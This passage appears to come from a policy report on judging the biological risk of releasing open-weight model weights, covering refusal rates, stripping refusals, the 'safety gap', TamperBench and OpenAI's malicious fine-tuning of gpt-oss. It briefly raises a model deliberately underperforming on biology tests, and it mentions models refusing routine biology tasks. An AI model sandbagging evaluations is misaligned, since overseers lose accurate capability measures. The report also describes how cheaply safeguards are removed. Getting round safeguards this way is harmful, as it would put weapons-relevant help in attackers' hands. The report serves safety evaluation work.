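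Scores on the knowledge tests varied much less. Four variants scored between about 59% and 62% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory virology, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. These scores leave out refused answers, but that probably makes little difference, because the test excludes overtly hazardous material and models have little reason to refuse it. SecureBio saw no refusals from GPT-5.5 on the same questions. A hosted test can therefore measure general virology skill quite well. It is less reliable for tasks closer to actual misuse, which matter most for a release decision.

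Overall, SecureBio found mixed changes in biological ability and no distinct jump. The model did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on virology and on dangerous human pathogens, and worse on molecular biology and very specialised knowledge. In a test of rebuilding published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, the railfree variant scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, sometimes beating the published results.

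For a model whose weights will be public, the railfree results are the most relevant, but they are only a starting point because anyone who downloads the model can train it further. SecureBio asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety fine-tuning, and says in its public reports when it thinks its access was insufficient.

### When a hosted score should affect a release decision

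A high score on a hosted model should count heavily, because a model that does well on a demanding task despite refusals and filters has the ability, and publishing the weights will not remove it. The UK's AI Security Institute interprets its own results this way. Engadget reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's simulated company network on all 12 attempts, with no guardrails against cyberattacks, and that the institute stressed this showed the model's minimum capability, not its upper limit. The same reasoning applies to biology. Readers should still check that the published weights are those of the hosted model, and that the score didn't depend on a tool that only the host could supply.

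A low score is weak evidence that the weights are safe, but only if the model rarely refused and the testers worked hard to get good answers. If the model refused often, a low score is hardly evidence at all, because refusals made the weaker test in the earlier probability example miss most dangerous models.

OpenAI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra's ability to come up with new biological threats met one of these conditions but not the other. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's account of the test. Two leading experts in pandemic science used a railfree model to look for sensitive information about existing and new threats. They concluded that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel scenarios. The model had no biological safeguards, so this is decent evidence of a real weakness. But OpenAI had told the experts to use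 minimal, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialised knowledge might at an early stage. The result is much weaker evidence of what a patient specialist could get from the same model with good tools.

A model might also deliberately give bad answers instead of refusing. These would look like genuine mistakes and would not show up in the refusal rate. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, noted that some of the biology scores had slipped slightly and worried that the model might be underperforming on purpose. He had no direct evidence, and a small drop has plenty of ordinary explanations.

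The refusal rate is almost no evidence of how dangerous the weights are. Marshall and colleagues state that refusal tests measure whether a model responds, not what it knows or can produce. Readers can use the rate to judge how far to trust a score and what somebody who runs the weights unaltered will encounter. But a developer that reports 99% refusals has described only its safeguards. OpenAI accepted this when it published gpt-oss, writing that tests of an open release should cover the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model.

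### Why misuse of the hosted model is a poor guide

A developer might also argue that its model's weights can't be very dangerous, because millions of people have used the hosted version over the past year and the company has found only a handful of attempts at biological misuse.

The small number of harmful replies from a hosted model depends on safeguards that will be missing once its weights are released. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model*, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, describes a group of ChatGPT users who asked about biological weapons and poisons. OpenAI's systems blocked most of the requests, but some users got step-by-step replies that a person with high-school biology could follow. OpenAI reportedly suspended the accounts, but the same people could have kept asking if they had had a downloaded copy.

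The count also depends on what the host detects. Five known cases in a year could mean that five people tried and the host caught them all, or that 500 tried and it caught one in a hundred. The host can't tell which from its own records.

The users of a hosted model also differ from the people who would download its weights. A careful attacker has good reason to avoid a service that logs his questions, so he may never appear in the host's figures. If a hosted model blocks him, he can turn to another one. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* makes the related point that strong safeguards on closed models give "little practical security" if capable and permissive open-weight models are freely available. But a popular chat application also attracts many curious or careless people who would never go to the trouble of running a large model themselves, so a hosted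 service might receive more bad requests than the downloaded copies. A hosted record can establish that some people try to misuse the model and, occasionally, that the safeguards failed.

### How to spot a report that confuses refusal with inability

Some of these signs are omissions that a developer can often fix by publishing one more number. Several signs together should make a reader doubt any claim about the weights.

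- The report gives a score without a refusal rate, or doesn't say whether refusals counted as wrong, counted as right or were left out.
- It gives only a refusal-corrected score for a model that refused a large part of the test.
- It names the product but not the version, the date, the tools, or which safeguards were on.
- It compares refusal rates measured under different conditions. SecureBio declined to draw a clear conclusion from GPT-5.5's lower refusal rate on hazardous prompts, because the figure for the older GPT-5.4 included classifiers and the one for GPT-5.5 didn't.
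- It counts any reply that opens with a refusal as a failure, without checking whether the rest of the reply did the task.
- It presents results from a refusal test as evidence about capability.
- It moves from "did not provide" in the results to "could not provide" in the conclusion.
- It draws a conclusion about published weights from tests of the hosted service alone, and mentions no attempt to test a version without refusals.

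## Testing a version that no longer refuses

Anyone who has a model's weights can train or edit its refusals away. A developer that wants to know what people could do with the weights therefore has to test a copy that no longer refuses.

A release case must test at least this refusal-stripped variant, because it takes so little effort to make. The variant has roughly the same knowledge as the published model but no longer refuses requests for it. A developer can foresee that somebody will make this variant without guessing what an attacker might teach the model or which tools he might connect to it. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in CTC Sentinel, a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point, reports that people have removed refusals from large open-weight systems within days of release.

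If the version that no longer refuses already crosses the developer's danger threshold, the developer can skip the more expensive tests and withhold the weights. If it doesn't, the developer still has to ask how much more capable further training could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* by training OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology.

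A developer can usually make a cleaner non-refusing version than an attacker can, because it still has checkpoints from before the refusal training. A very early checkpoint is unsuitable because it may not follow instructions well yet, and its score would then understate what the finished model can do. Outsiders will make a version without safeguards after the release even if nobody makes one beforehand, and the developer can limit the risk of making its own by keeping it on secured machines and deleting it after the tests.

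### How easily refusals come off

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. Researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada and at FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI security, led the work. For each model and each kind of tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on a general knowledge test by more than 10%. To measure harm, they sent the altered model harmful requests, and a grading program scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how far the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering.

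Other researchers had trained five of the 21, all versions of a single Llama model, to resist tampering, and those failed too. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) likewise found that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer consistently undo existing techniques of that kind.

*Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, a University of Waterloo news release, describes the 21 models as leading. That is generous, because the main comparison stopped at models with 8 billion weights and further experiments used models with 32 and 70 billion, whereas Beam has about 500 billion. The study is strong evidence that people can remove refusals from small and medium-sized models, but it doesn't establish whether they can do the same with frontier models.

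The evidence on larger models is more limited. A July 2026 article in CTC Sentinel cites work in which researchers cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-weight model to roughly 1% for less than $200, and a later demonstration on Kimi K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion weights. It also reports a pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, sent 27 models requests for help with terrorism. The two stripped copies among them complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. But the article warns that the results of stripping the largest models are uncertain and that it often makes them perform worse. When the article was published, nobody outside the developer Moonshot AI could say how stripping would affect Kimi K2's successor, Kimi K3.

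None of these results measures how much a model knows about biology once its safeguards are removed. Guerra's team at RAND studied both that question and how easily safeguards can be removed, and found that the open-weight models it tested had capabilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. Easy removal matters more for models like these, because removing the safeguards from a model that knows little biology does little harm. Guerra concluded that obtaining a highly capable open model and removing its safeguards is "within reach of many capable actors". She described the study in an interview without naming models or giving scores, so her account gives a developer good reason to run this test but doesn't show how the developer's own model would perform.

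Some models have hardly any refusals to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses) set by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. For tasks like these, evaluators can test the published model without first removing its refusals.

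### The safety gap

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to measure how much dangerous capability a model's refusals hide. It defines a model's effective dangerous capability as its ability to give accurate, usable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this capability between the finished model and the same model with its safeguards removed.

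The direct way to measure it would be to send realistic requests about weapons and have experts check the answers. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such test, and thought that publishing one could itself be a security risk. They measured two things separately and multiplied them:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions that are mostly harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. The compliance rate comes from open-ended harmful requests, 283 of them about biological weapons. Dombrowski and colleagues generated these requests because existing sets, including the one Hossain and colleagues later used, mostly cover ordinary crime.

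They applied this to two families of models, Llama-3 from Meta and Qwen-2.5 from Alibaba, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion weights, and found that the gap widened as the models grew. The formula makes it easy to see why. If removing the safeguards raises compliance from C₀ to C₁ and leaves accuracy A unchanged, the gap is

A × (C₁ − C₀).

Suppose removing refusals raises compliance from 20% to 95% in both a small model and a large one. If the small model answers 40% of the knowledge questions correctly when it complies, its score rises by 30 percentage points. If the large model answers 80% correctly, its score rises by 60, twice as much for the same change in compliance. A developer that tests only the refusing version will therefore tend to underestimate its larger models by more.

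Later work supports one of the two parts of this finding. Hossain and colleagues got high compliance from every model they compared, whatever its size. They did not measure how the gap in biology changes with size, so their study doesn't independently confirm the trend. The trend also depends on developers continuing to train refusals into their larger models. GLM-5.2 refused nothing in SaferAI's tests and was only a few months behind the leading closed models on biology and hacking tasks, so it was highly capable on those tasks but had almost no safety gap.

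A small difference between a model's scores before and after an attempt to remove its safeguards is not evidence that the model is safe to publish. The model may have little relevant knowledge, the attempt may have failed, or there may have been no safeguards to remove. A release decision should be based on the model's capability without safeguards.

That figure is also rough, because multiplying the two rates assumes that a model is as accurate on open-ended requests about weapons as it is on harmless multiple-choice questions. A model that knew nothing and complied with everything would score about 25% by guessing among four options. A model might score much higher than that and still be unable to explain a procedure in usable detail.

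### How a crude alteration makes a model look safer

Editing a model to remove its refusals can damage other things it has learned, and this damage can make the model look more or less dangerous, depending on the test. A test of willingness can overstate the danger, because a damaged model may agree to everything and then write confident nonsense. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability a model could lose, some of the altered models scored high for harmfulness although they had probably lost much of the ability needed to give real help.

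Most biology tests measure knowledge, and on these tests, damage from removing the refusals makes the model look safer. The developer sees the model answer every question but get many wrong, and concludes that it doesn't know much biology. A more careful attacker then removes the refusals without damaging the model and gets a more capable model than the one the developer tested.

The invented figures below show how this could happen to a developer whose danger threshold is 60% on a biology test. The neutral test covers subjects that give the published model no reason to refuse.

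| Version | Refusals on the biology test | Score on a neutral test | Score on the biology test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published model | 50% | 80% | 35% |
| Stripped by method A | 1% | 64% | 48% |
| Stripped by method B | 22% | 80% | 55% |
| Stripped by method C | 1% | 79% | 68% |

A developer that tried only method A would correctly report that the model no longer refuses and still scores well below the threshold, but the model also lost a fifth of its general ability. Method B did no visible damage but left many refusals in place. Only the version made with method C fairly shows what the weights can do, and it scores above the threshold.

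### Checking that the test is valid

The tester should measure refusals on the biology test itself. A model that has stopped refusing a general set of harmful requests may still refuse questions about pathogens, because refusal rates vary widely by subject. In the Tech Against Terrorism pilot, models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of those about operational security. A low overall refusal rate can also hide a much higher rate on one topic. If a tenth of the questions concern dangerous pathogens and the model refuses 30% of those and nothing else, its overall rate is only 3%.

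Harmless-looking questions also need to be checked for refusals. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) gave AI agents 107 biology tasks, some routine research and some constructed to resemble threats. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the constructed threats. The two rates were closely correlated across models (0.91), which suggests that models were reacting to the surface wording. A tester who assumes that a model will answer harmless-looking questions could easily mistake refusals for ignorance.

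Testers should next sort the failures by cause. Reflection AI ran each of its automated biology tests on Beam three times. On the knowledge questions, it counted a reply as a refusal only if the model explicitly said it was unwilling to answer, so wrong, incomplete, cut-off or unreadable answers did not count. That rule is sensible, but cut-off and unreadable answers aren't good evidence of inability either. A reply may stop halfway because the tester set the length limit too low, or be garbled because the alteration damaged the model. Testers should count such replies separately and run those questions again.

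Some replies open with a refusal and then do the task anyway, as some of GPT-5.5's did. These made up 15% of all replies in the Tech Against Terrorism pilot. A model whose refusals have been only partly removed may also agree to help and then give an answer too vague to use. A program that only looks for refusal phrases would misjudge both kinds of reply.

Dombrowski and colleagues avoided most of this on multiple-choice questions. They scored the answer letter to which the model assigned the highest probability at the start of its reply, even where the model would have gone on to refuse. This separates the model's knowledge from its willingness to answer. But the model has no chance to reason before answering, so the method probably understates what newer reasoning models can do. It also can't score a written plan or a laboratory task.

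To check whether the alteration damaged the model, the tester compares its scores on a neutral test before and after. The original model must rarely refuse questions on that test, or else removing the refusals will raise the score and hide the damage. Hossain and colleagues used 560 general knowledge questions and accepted a drop of up to 10% of the original score. That allowance suited their purpose of showing that people can make models harmful without ruining them, but it is too generous for a developer trying to rule out a danger. If the alteration also lowers the biology score by 10%, a model with a true score of 65% will score 58.5% and fall below a 60% threshold.

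Small losses are hard to detect. With 560 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about four points either way. Testers can reduce this margin by using more questions, or remove much of the noise by comparing the two versions question by question.

A general test may also miss damage to a model's ability in biology. In Hossain and colleagues' study, when general knowledge scores fell by 10% or more, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least as much in 79% to 89% of cases. General knowledge is therefore a decent but imperfect guide to other abilities, and none of those four is biology. Adding a set of harmless biology questions would fill this gap.

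Finally, the developer should try more than one way of removing the refusals and rely on the highest biology score. This slightly exaggerates the model's ability, because chance partly determines which score is highest, but overestimating is the safer error for a developer trying to rule out a danger. If two very different methods leave the neutral score intact and give similar biology scores, the developer can be fairly confident that neither method did the model much damage. If every method damages the model, the test is inconclusive. Attackers may have the same problem, which gives some protection, but only until one of them finds a better method.

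### How often developers run such tests

Testing nine kinds of tampering with 40 settings each takes 360 attempts per model, and nobody is likely to repeat that on a model of Beam's size. Casper and colleagues hold that testing models under tampering is necessary to judge the real risk of open weights, but they point to the computing power required as a particular obstacle. A developer doesn't need 360 attempts, though, because it knows how it trained the model and should learn more from a few carefully chosen variants than from hundreds chosen without that knowledge.

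In mid-2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that the leading open-weight developers had tested versions of their models that no longer refuse. Meta said it had assessed Llama for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks but published neither its methods nor its results. Alibaba reported that Qwen-2.5 showed low compliance with requests about crime, fraud, pornography and privacy, but it apparently tested the model with its safeguards in place. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for its models.

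Paskov and colleagues reviewed 37 model families and found that little had improved by April 2026. They attribute the problem to testing practices that developers designed largely for closed models, where people use the same version that was tested.

The time required is a poor reason for not testing the version that no longer refuses, in particular. CTC Sentinel estimates that a competent team could find out in a few weeks whether people can remove the guardrails from a frontier open-weight model.

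## Testing a version trained to be more dangerous: OpenAI's gpt-oss

Testers can measure a model's existing knowledge by using a copy that no longer refuses requests. An attacker with enough money and skill could go further and train that copy to be better at biology. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to do this themselves. In their method, which they called malicious fine-tuning (MFT), testers train a model to be as capable as possible in a dangerous field, then measure how far an attacker might get.

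In its model card, OpenAI asked whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing the model would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. The first question is about absolute risk, while the second is about marginal risk because it compares the model with other open-weight models.

### The assumed attacker

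Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who understands machine learning, has good systems for training models, can collect specialist data, and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. They assumed this attacker could retrain gpt-oss extensively but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch.

This attacker is much more skilled than the novice in OpenAI's definition of High, but the novice doesn't have to train the model. Someone who knows machine learning could train it and pass it on.

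The attacker's assumed budget might also pay for a good part of the computing used to train the original model. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $4.2 million, which is a seven-figure sum like the budget. Building such a model also takes data, staff and many failed experiments, so the attacker's lack of expertise is a more convincing obstacle than his lack of money.

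### Removing refusals, then raising ability

OpenAI trained the model in two stages, both using reinforcement learning. In the first, it rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with a little tuning the model kept its scores on general tests such as GPQA.

In the second stage, OpenAI trained the model to do better at biology while using a web browser. Its earlier work had found that browsing substantially raises scores on tests of biological risk. OpenAI used the same training system as for its reasoning models, which few attackers could match. Wallace and colleagues described the process only in general terms and did not release the altered weights, to avoid helping anyone repeat it.

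OpenAI's researchers report that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browsing tool. This is a little worrying, because neither obviously requires a seven-figure budget. People can strip refusals cheaply, and the published gpt-oss can already use a browser. The specialist training seems to have added less. Perhaps gpt-oss had little left to gain after OpenAI's extensive reinforcement learning, or perhaps the specialist training was too limited to teach it much.

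### The tests and the experts

OpenAI used four main biology tests. In two of them, the model has to work out why a laboratory procedure failed. One of these, ProtocolQA, uses published procedures with a serious mistake added to each. The questions describe the result, and the model has to say how to fix the procedure. OpenAI rewrote 108 of ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions as short-answer questions, and 19 scientists with PhDs answered them for comparison.

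A model with a browser might find published procedures online, so OpenAI blocked some sites and built a test called TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used in the lab that weren't available online. The final set had 52 procedures with three questions each. Twelve experts and the models answered the same 52 questions, one per procedure.

OpenAI developed the other two tests with Gryphon Scientific, a company with experience with dangerous biological agents. Gryphon Free Response asks for long answers about creating a biological threat, and a grading program marks the answers against a detailed rubric. The tacit knowledge test is multiple-choice. Gryphon Free Response was the only one of the four tests on which the published model often refused to answer.

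| Test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the experts | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | Below | One point above |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | Below | Below |

The baselines in the table measure different things. On the tacit knowledge test, the 80% baseline is the score for the answers that most experts chose, so it reflects the group's combined judgement. An individual expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, and every model OpenAI tested beat that. Whether the model knows as much as an expert therefore depends on whether it is compared with one good expert or with the whole panel.

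On ProtocolQA, Wallace and colleagues describe 54% as the 80th-percentile expert score, while OpenAI's model card calls it the consensus baseline. The disagreement doesn't affect the result, because the models also scored below the median expert's 42%. The TroubleshootingBench baseline is also an 80th percentile, but it comes from only 12 experts. It is therefore close to the third-best person's score, and a different group of 12 could have produced a noticeably different baseline.

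### What the training changed

The published gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. After the training, the model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Much of this change must come from knowledge the model already had.

Finding faults in laboratory procedures was much harder for the model, which scored below the experts on both debugging tests even though OpenAI had given it extra training aimed at this weakness. OpenAI also notes in its model card that gpt-oss can't process images. This limits its use in laboratory work that depends on looking at results, though a user could describe the results or ask another model to do so.

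OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned model with o3, a hosted reasoning model that it had judged to be below High. It used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what somebody could get from the hosted model by evading its safeguards or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. In Wallace and colleagues' results, fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge, a difference too small to matter much, and trailed it on the other three tests. The model card puts o3 ahead on tacit knowledge too, but Wallace and colleagues used a near-final version of gpt-oss and warn that their figures aren't exactly comparable with the card's.

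The fine-tuned model was generally the strongest of the open-weight models in the comparison, though OpenAI had not fine-tuned the others. It scored about the same as Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge and slightly higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 on ProtocolQA. On TroubleshootingBench, even gpt-oss without malicious fine-tuning scored higher than the other open-weight models by a statistically significant margin.

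SecureBio ran four more tests with OpenAI, covering human pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and very specialised biology. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also set longer design problems and tasks for AI agents, and had people probe the model by hand. According to OpenAI's model card, SecureBio found across all this work that the fine-tuned model remained below o3 in "overall reliability and depth". A model can match another on separate questions and still do worse on a long task, where an early mistake can ruin later steps.

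Wallace and colleagues had the model answer each tacit knowledge question several times independently and took the most common answer, but this did not improve the score. The result shows that voting doesn't help, but repeated attempts could still be useful. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. With enough votes, the wrong answer will nearly always win, but ten attempts would include the right answer at least once about 97% of the time. Someone who could recognise the right answer, or easily test several candidates, would benefit from the extra attempts. A novice usually couldn't do either, so the result is more reassuring about novices than about trained biologists.

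For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained a separate version on hacking puzzles, but the training achieved little. The score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No version completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. About 74% of the time, the trained version didn't try to use its browser. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need about 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set.

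### Why the debugging tests mattered so much

According to the model card, the model is strong at answering questions about biology and harmful scenarios but falls short on complex protocol debugging. OpenAI's conclusion that it had not reached High therefore seems to depend heavily on the debugging tests.

The same had been true of o3, which beat the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, according to METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. ProtocolQA was the exception, which made it especially important in deciding whether a model counted as High. One recommendation from OpenAI's outside reviewers was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, replying that it gave a safety signal no other test provided and that removing it would leave a major gap.

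Both positions are reasonable. People who can't find out why an experiment failed will struggle in a laboratory, however much they have read, so debugging is a sensible skill to test. But if a model's rating depends on one or two tests, faults in those tests matter a lot. METR reports that an earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated the models' performance, and OpenAI had to correct it and rerun all the models.

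### METR's review

METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed OpenAI's method before the release. OpenAI gave them an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial run on another of its models, o4-mini. OpenAI then took their advice into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. OpenAI then made useful changes. It gave the model more training on problems like those in ProtocolQA, stated what resources it assumed an attacker would have, and reported results for a version with only the refusals removed.

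OpenAI and METR give slightly different counts of the recommendations OpenAI adopted. OpenAI reports in its model card that it acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, including nine of the 12 marked as highly urgent. METR takes the card to mean that OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight. METR counts five of its six urgent recommendations as implemented and the sixth as only partly addressed.

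The sixth was a request for clear, justified criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI had not published which expert baselines a model would need to beat, or on how many tests. It replied that it decides through "a holistic process" that also considers the threats and the available safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after publication, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning limits it had fixed before testing. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were or how it had justified and registered them.

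METR's complaint is serious. The fine-tuned model beat the experts on Gryphon Free Response and scored below them on both debugging tests, while the tacit knowledge result depends on which expert score one uses. If a model must beat the experts on every test to count as High, gpt-oss was clearly below the threshold. If strong results on some tests can make up for weak ones on others, its rating is much less clear. Outsiders can check OpenAI's scores but not how it got from the scores to the rating. Fixing the limits in advance protects a developer against moving them to suit a result, but outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that it did so.

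METR suggests that developers should ideally publish their thresholds and not change them for each new model. Since new tests keep appearing, it would also accept regular updates, provided the developer shows the updated thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before running any test that uses them.

OpenAI also limited the review to recommendations that it could carry out within 14 working days with data it could obtain, which ruled out anything like a long laboratory trial. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its write-up. OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, in the passage about thresholds, because it considered the drafts confidential. METR says the approval process did not change its conclusions.

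The review also left out attackers, or legitimate companies, with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. The start-up may mean no harm, but an attacker could start from its improved model and would need much less money. This seems at least as likely as a malicious group spending millions of dollars to do the training itself, and we can't tell from OpenAI's experiment how capable the start-up's model would be.

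### An upper bound or a stronger lower bound

The experiment by Wallace and colleagues is better understood as a much stronger lower bound on what anyone could do with gpt-oss, although the phrase "worst-case" in the paper's title might suggest an upper bound. It shows that the model can reach at least these scores, and it makes much higher ones less likely without ruling them out.

Wallace and colleagues admit that they may have underestimated the model for several reasons. Their training sets were fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills. The fine-tuned model had only basic tools, although other researchers have got better results from systems in which one agent tracks a plan and assigns parts of the work to other agents. An attacker might also combine several models or use specialist software.

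OpenAI also did no additional pre-training, which would have extended the model's long initial training run. Reinforcement learning is good at teaching a model to use what it knows, but many harmful capabilities depend on knowing particular facts. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's original data, and an attacker could try to put it back. The attacker in OpenAI's scenario could probably pay for some of this extra training, so leaving it out is one of the test's more important gaps.

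The choice of reinforcement learning also matters, because Clymer and colleagues trust a model's failure less after reinforcement learning than after training on human demonstrations. OpenAI tried training on successful examples in cybersecurity and found that this made no real difference, but it did not report the same experiment in biology.

OpenAI also turned down a recommendation to measure what an attacker could do with two models together, using a hosted model for most questions and gpt-oss for those the hosted model refused. OpenAI answered that hosted models rarely refuse its harmless proxy questions, so the combined score would provide little information. That is a fair point about those tests, but a real attacker would have questions that hosted models do refuse, and could use gpt-oss to answer them.

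The scores are also subject to statistical error. Wallace and colleagues say that some of their confidence intervals are several points wide. If a model answers 52 questions once each and gets 30% right, the 95% margin of error is about 12 points either way. That score is below the 36.4% baseline on TroubleshootingBench, but the model's true success rate on questions of that kind could be above it. Two debugging tests that agree are better evidence than one, though they might share the same blind spots.

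Still, the attackers OpenAI had in mind, a few skilled people with rented computers, would probably have worse training methods than OpenAI and less access to biologists. Wallace and colleagues note that some of the data took more expertise to assemble than a novice is likely to have. The scores may therefore be higher than most attackers would have achieved in 2025, even if they are a lower bound on what the weights allow. This is reasonable evidence that gpt-oss was below o3's level in the hands of such people. It is weaker evidence about a large company, a government or anyone working with the better tools of later years.

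The underestimate matters more the closer the fine-tuned model is to High. Small training sets and a few missing tools probably don't change the conclusion if High begins 20 points above the model's scores, but they easily could if it begins three points above. OpenAI has not published its thresholds, so nobody outside the company can tell which case is closer to the truth.

### What has happened since

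A later version of the paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. In its abstract, Wallace and colleagues conclude that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited". The first version said only that the findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

No outside group appears to have published a repeat of the biology training or an attempt to push gpt-oss further. This isn't surprising, given the cost, the need for specialist data and the general terms in which OpenAI described its method. Outsiders have tested the published version, but those tests don't show how dangerous further training could make it. Marshall and colleagues tested refusals with a set of prompts called BioTIER, and gpt-oss-120b scored 47.1% for refusing hazardous requests, the best result of any open-weight model they tested. That score measures safeguards that OpenAI removed in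 the first stage of its own training experiment.

The lack of published results is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI found the limit. A company that improved the model for drug research might have no reason to run weapons-related tests on it, and an attacker who succeeded would be unlikely to publish the scores. Because the weights remain available, an independent group with OpenAI's data and a comparable budget could still resolve much of the uncertainty.

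Some later developers have adopted part of OpenAI's approach. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released two open-weight models in 2026, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that it fine-tuned versions of both to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on biological and other weapons and cyberattacks. This resembles the first stage of OpenAI's experiment, and Thinking Machines credits OpenAI for the framework. It found no new uplift over existing open-weight models. However, it describes no second stage of training to raise the models' ability in biology and gives no scores, so readers can't judge how close the models came to any danger threshold.

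Meta took a less demanding approach with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that it released in August 2026. Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, a copy of Meta's model card, reports scores on biology and chemistry tests and finds the model roughly level with others of its size and weaker than larger open-weight models. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to enable new threats. The card mentions no attempt to make the model more dangerous by fine-tuning it. Omitting such a test is easier to defend for a small model well behind others already available than for a leading one. In their framework for open-weight models near the frontier, Tse and colleagues treat worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before release.

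### Whether o3 is still a useful ceiling

In August 2025, o3 was a convenient reference point because it was among OpenAI's most capable models and the company had already decided that it was below High. If fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, OpenAI could argue that the fine-tuned model was below High too. But METR describes o3 as close to the threshold, so even a slightly better model might have crossed it.

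Open-weight models have since become more capable. The card that Unsloth reproduces gives scores for Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, on three of the SecureBio tests that OpenAI used for gpt-oss. Kimi K3 scored 58.9% on molecular biology, 59.6% on human pathogens and 48.0% on virology troubleshooting, where the average expert scores about 22%. The virology score isn't directly comparable with the 2025 results, because OpenAI used only the 101 questions that don't need images. Meta reported Kimi K3's scores for context, and there is no sign that it fine-tuned the model to raise them.

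Models have also started to do well on longer tasks, where SecureBio had found fine-tuned gpt-oss less reliable than o3. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on three practical tasks, such as designing DNA fragments and programming a laboratory robot. Human participants spent 175 hours on the tasks and averaged between 20% and 33%. Every model tested beat the median participant, including the open-weight models Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, which rarely refused. The human scores were low partly because people made programming errors as well as biological ones, so the comparison doesn't show that the models are better biologists. But it suggests that question-and-answer tests, which made up most of OpenAI's 2025 experiment, no longer cover enough of what a model can do.

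o3 is still a usable ceiling for a small or weak model. OpenAI defined High by how much a model could help a novice, and the existence of better models doesn't make that standard easier to meet. If OpenAI was right that o3 is below High, a new model that stays well below o3 after serious malicious fine-tuning should also be below High.

The comparison with o3 is much less useful for a leading open-weight model in late 2026. Such a model may well beat o3 before anyone fine-tunes it, and its developer would then need to know how far above o3 the danger begins. Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open models might reach OpenAI's High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace. Other developers can use OpenAI's method to measure how capable a retrained model is, but they can't use OpenAI's threshold to interpret the result until the company publishes that threshold.

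## What biology test scores say about real help to an attacker

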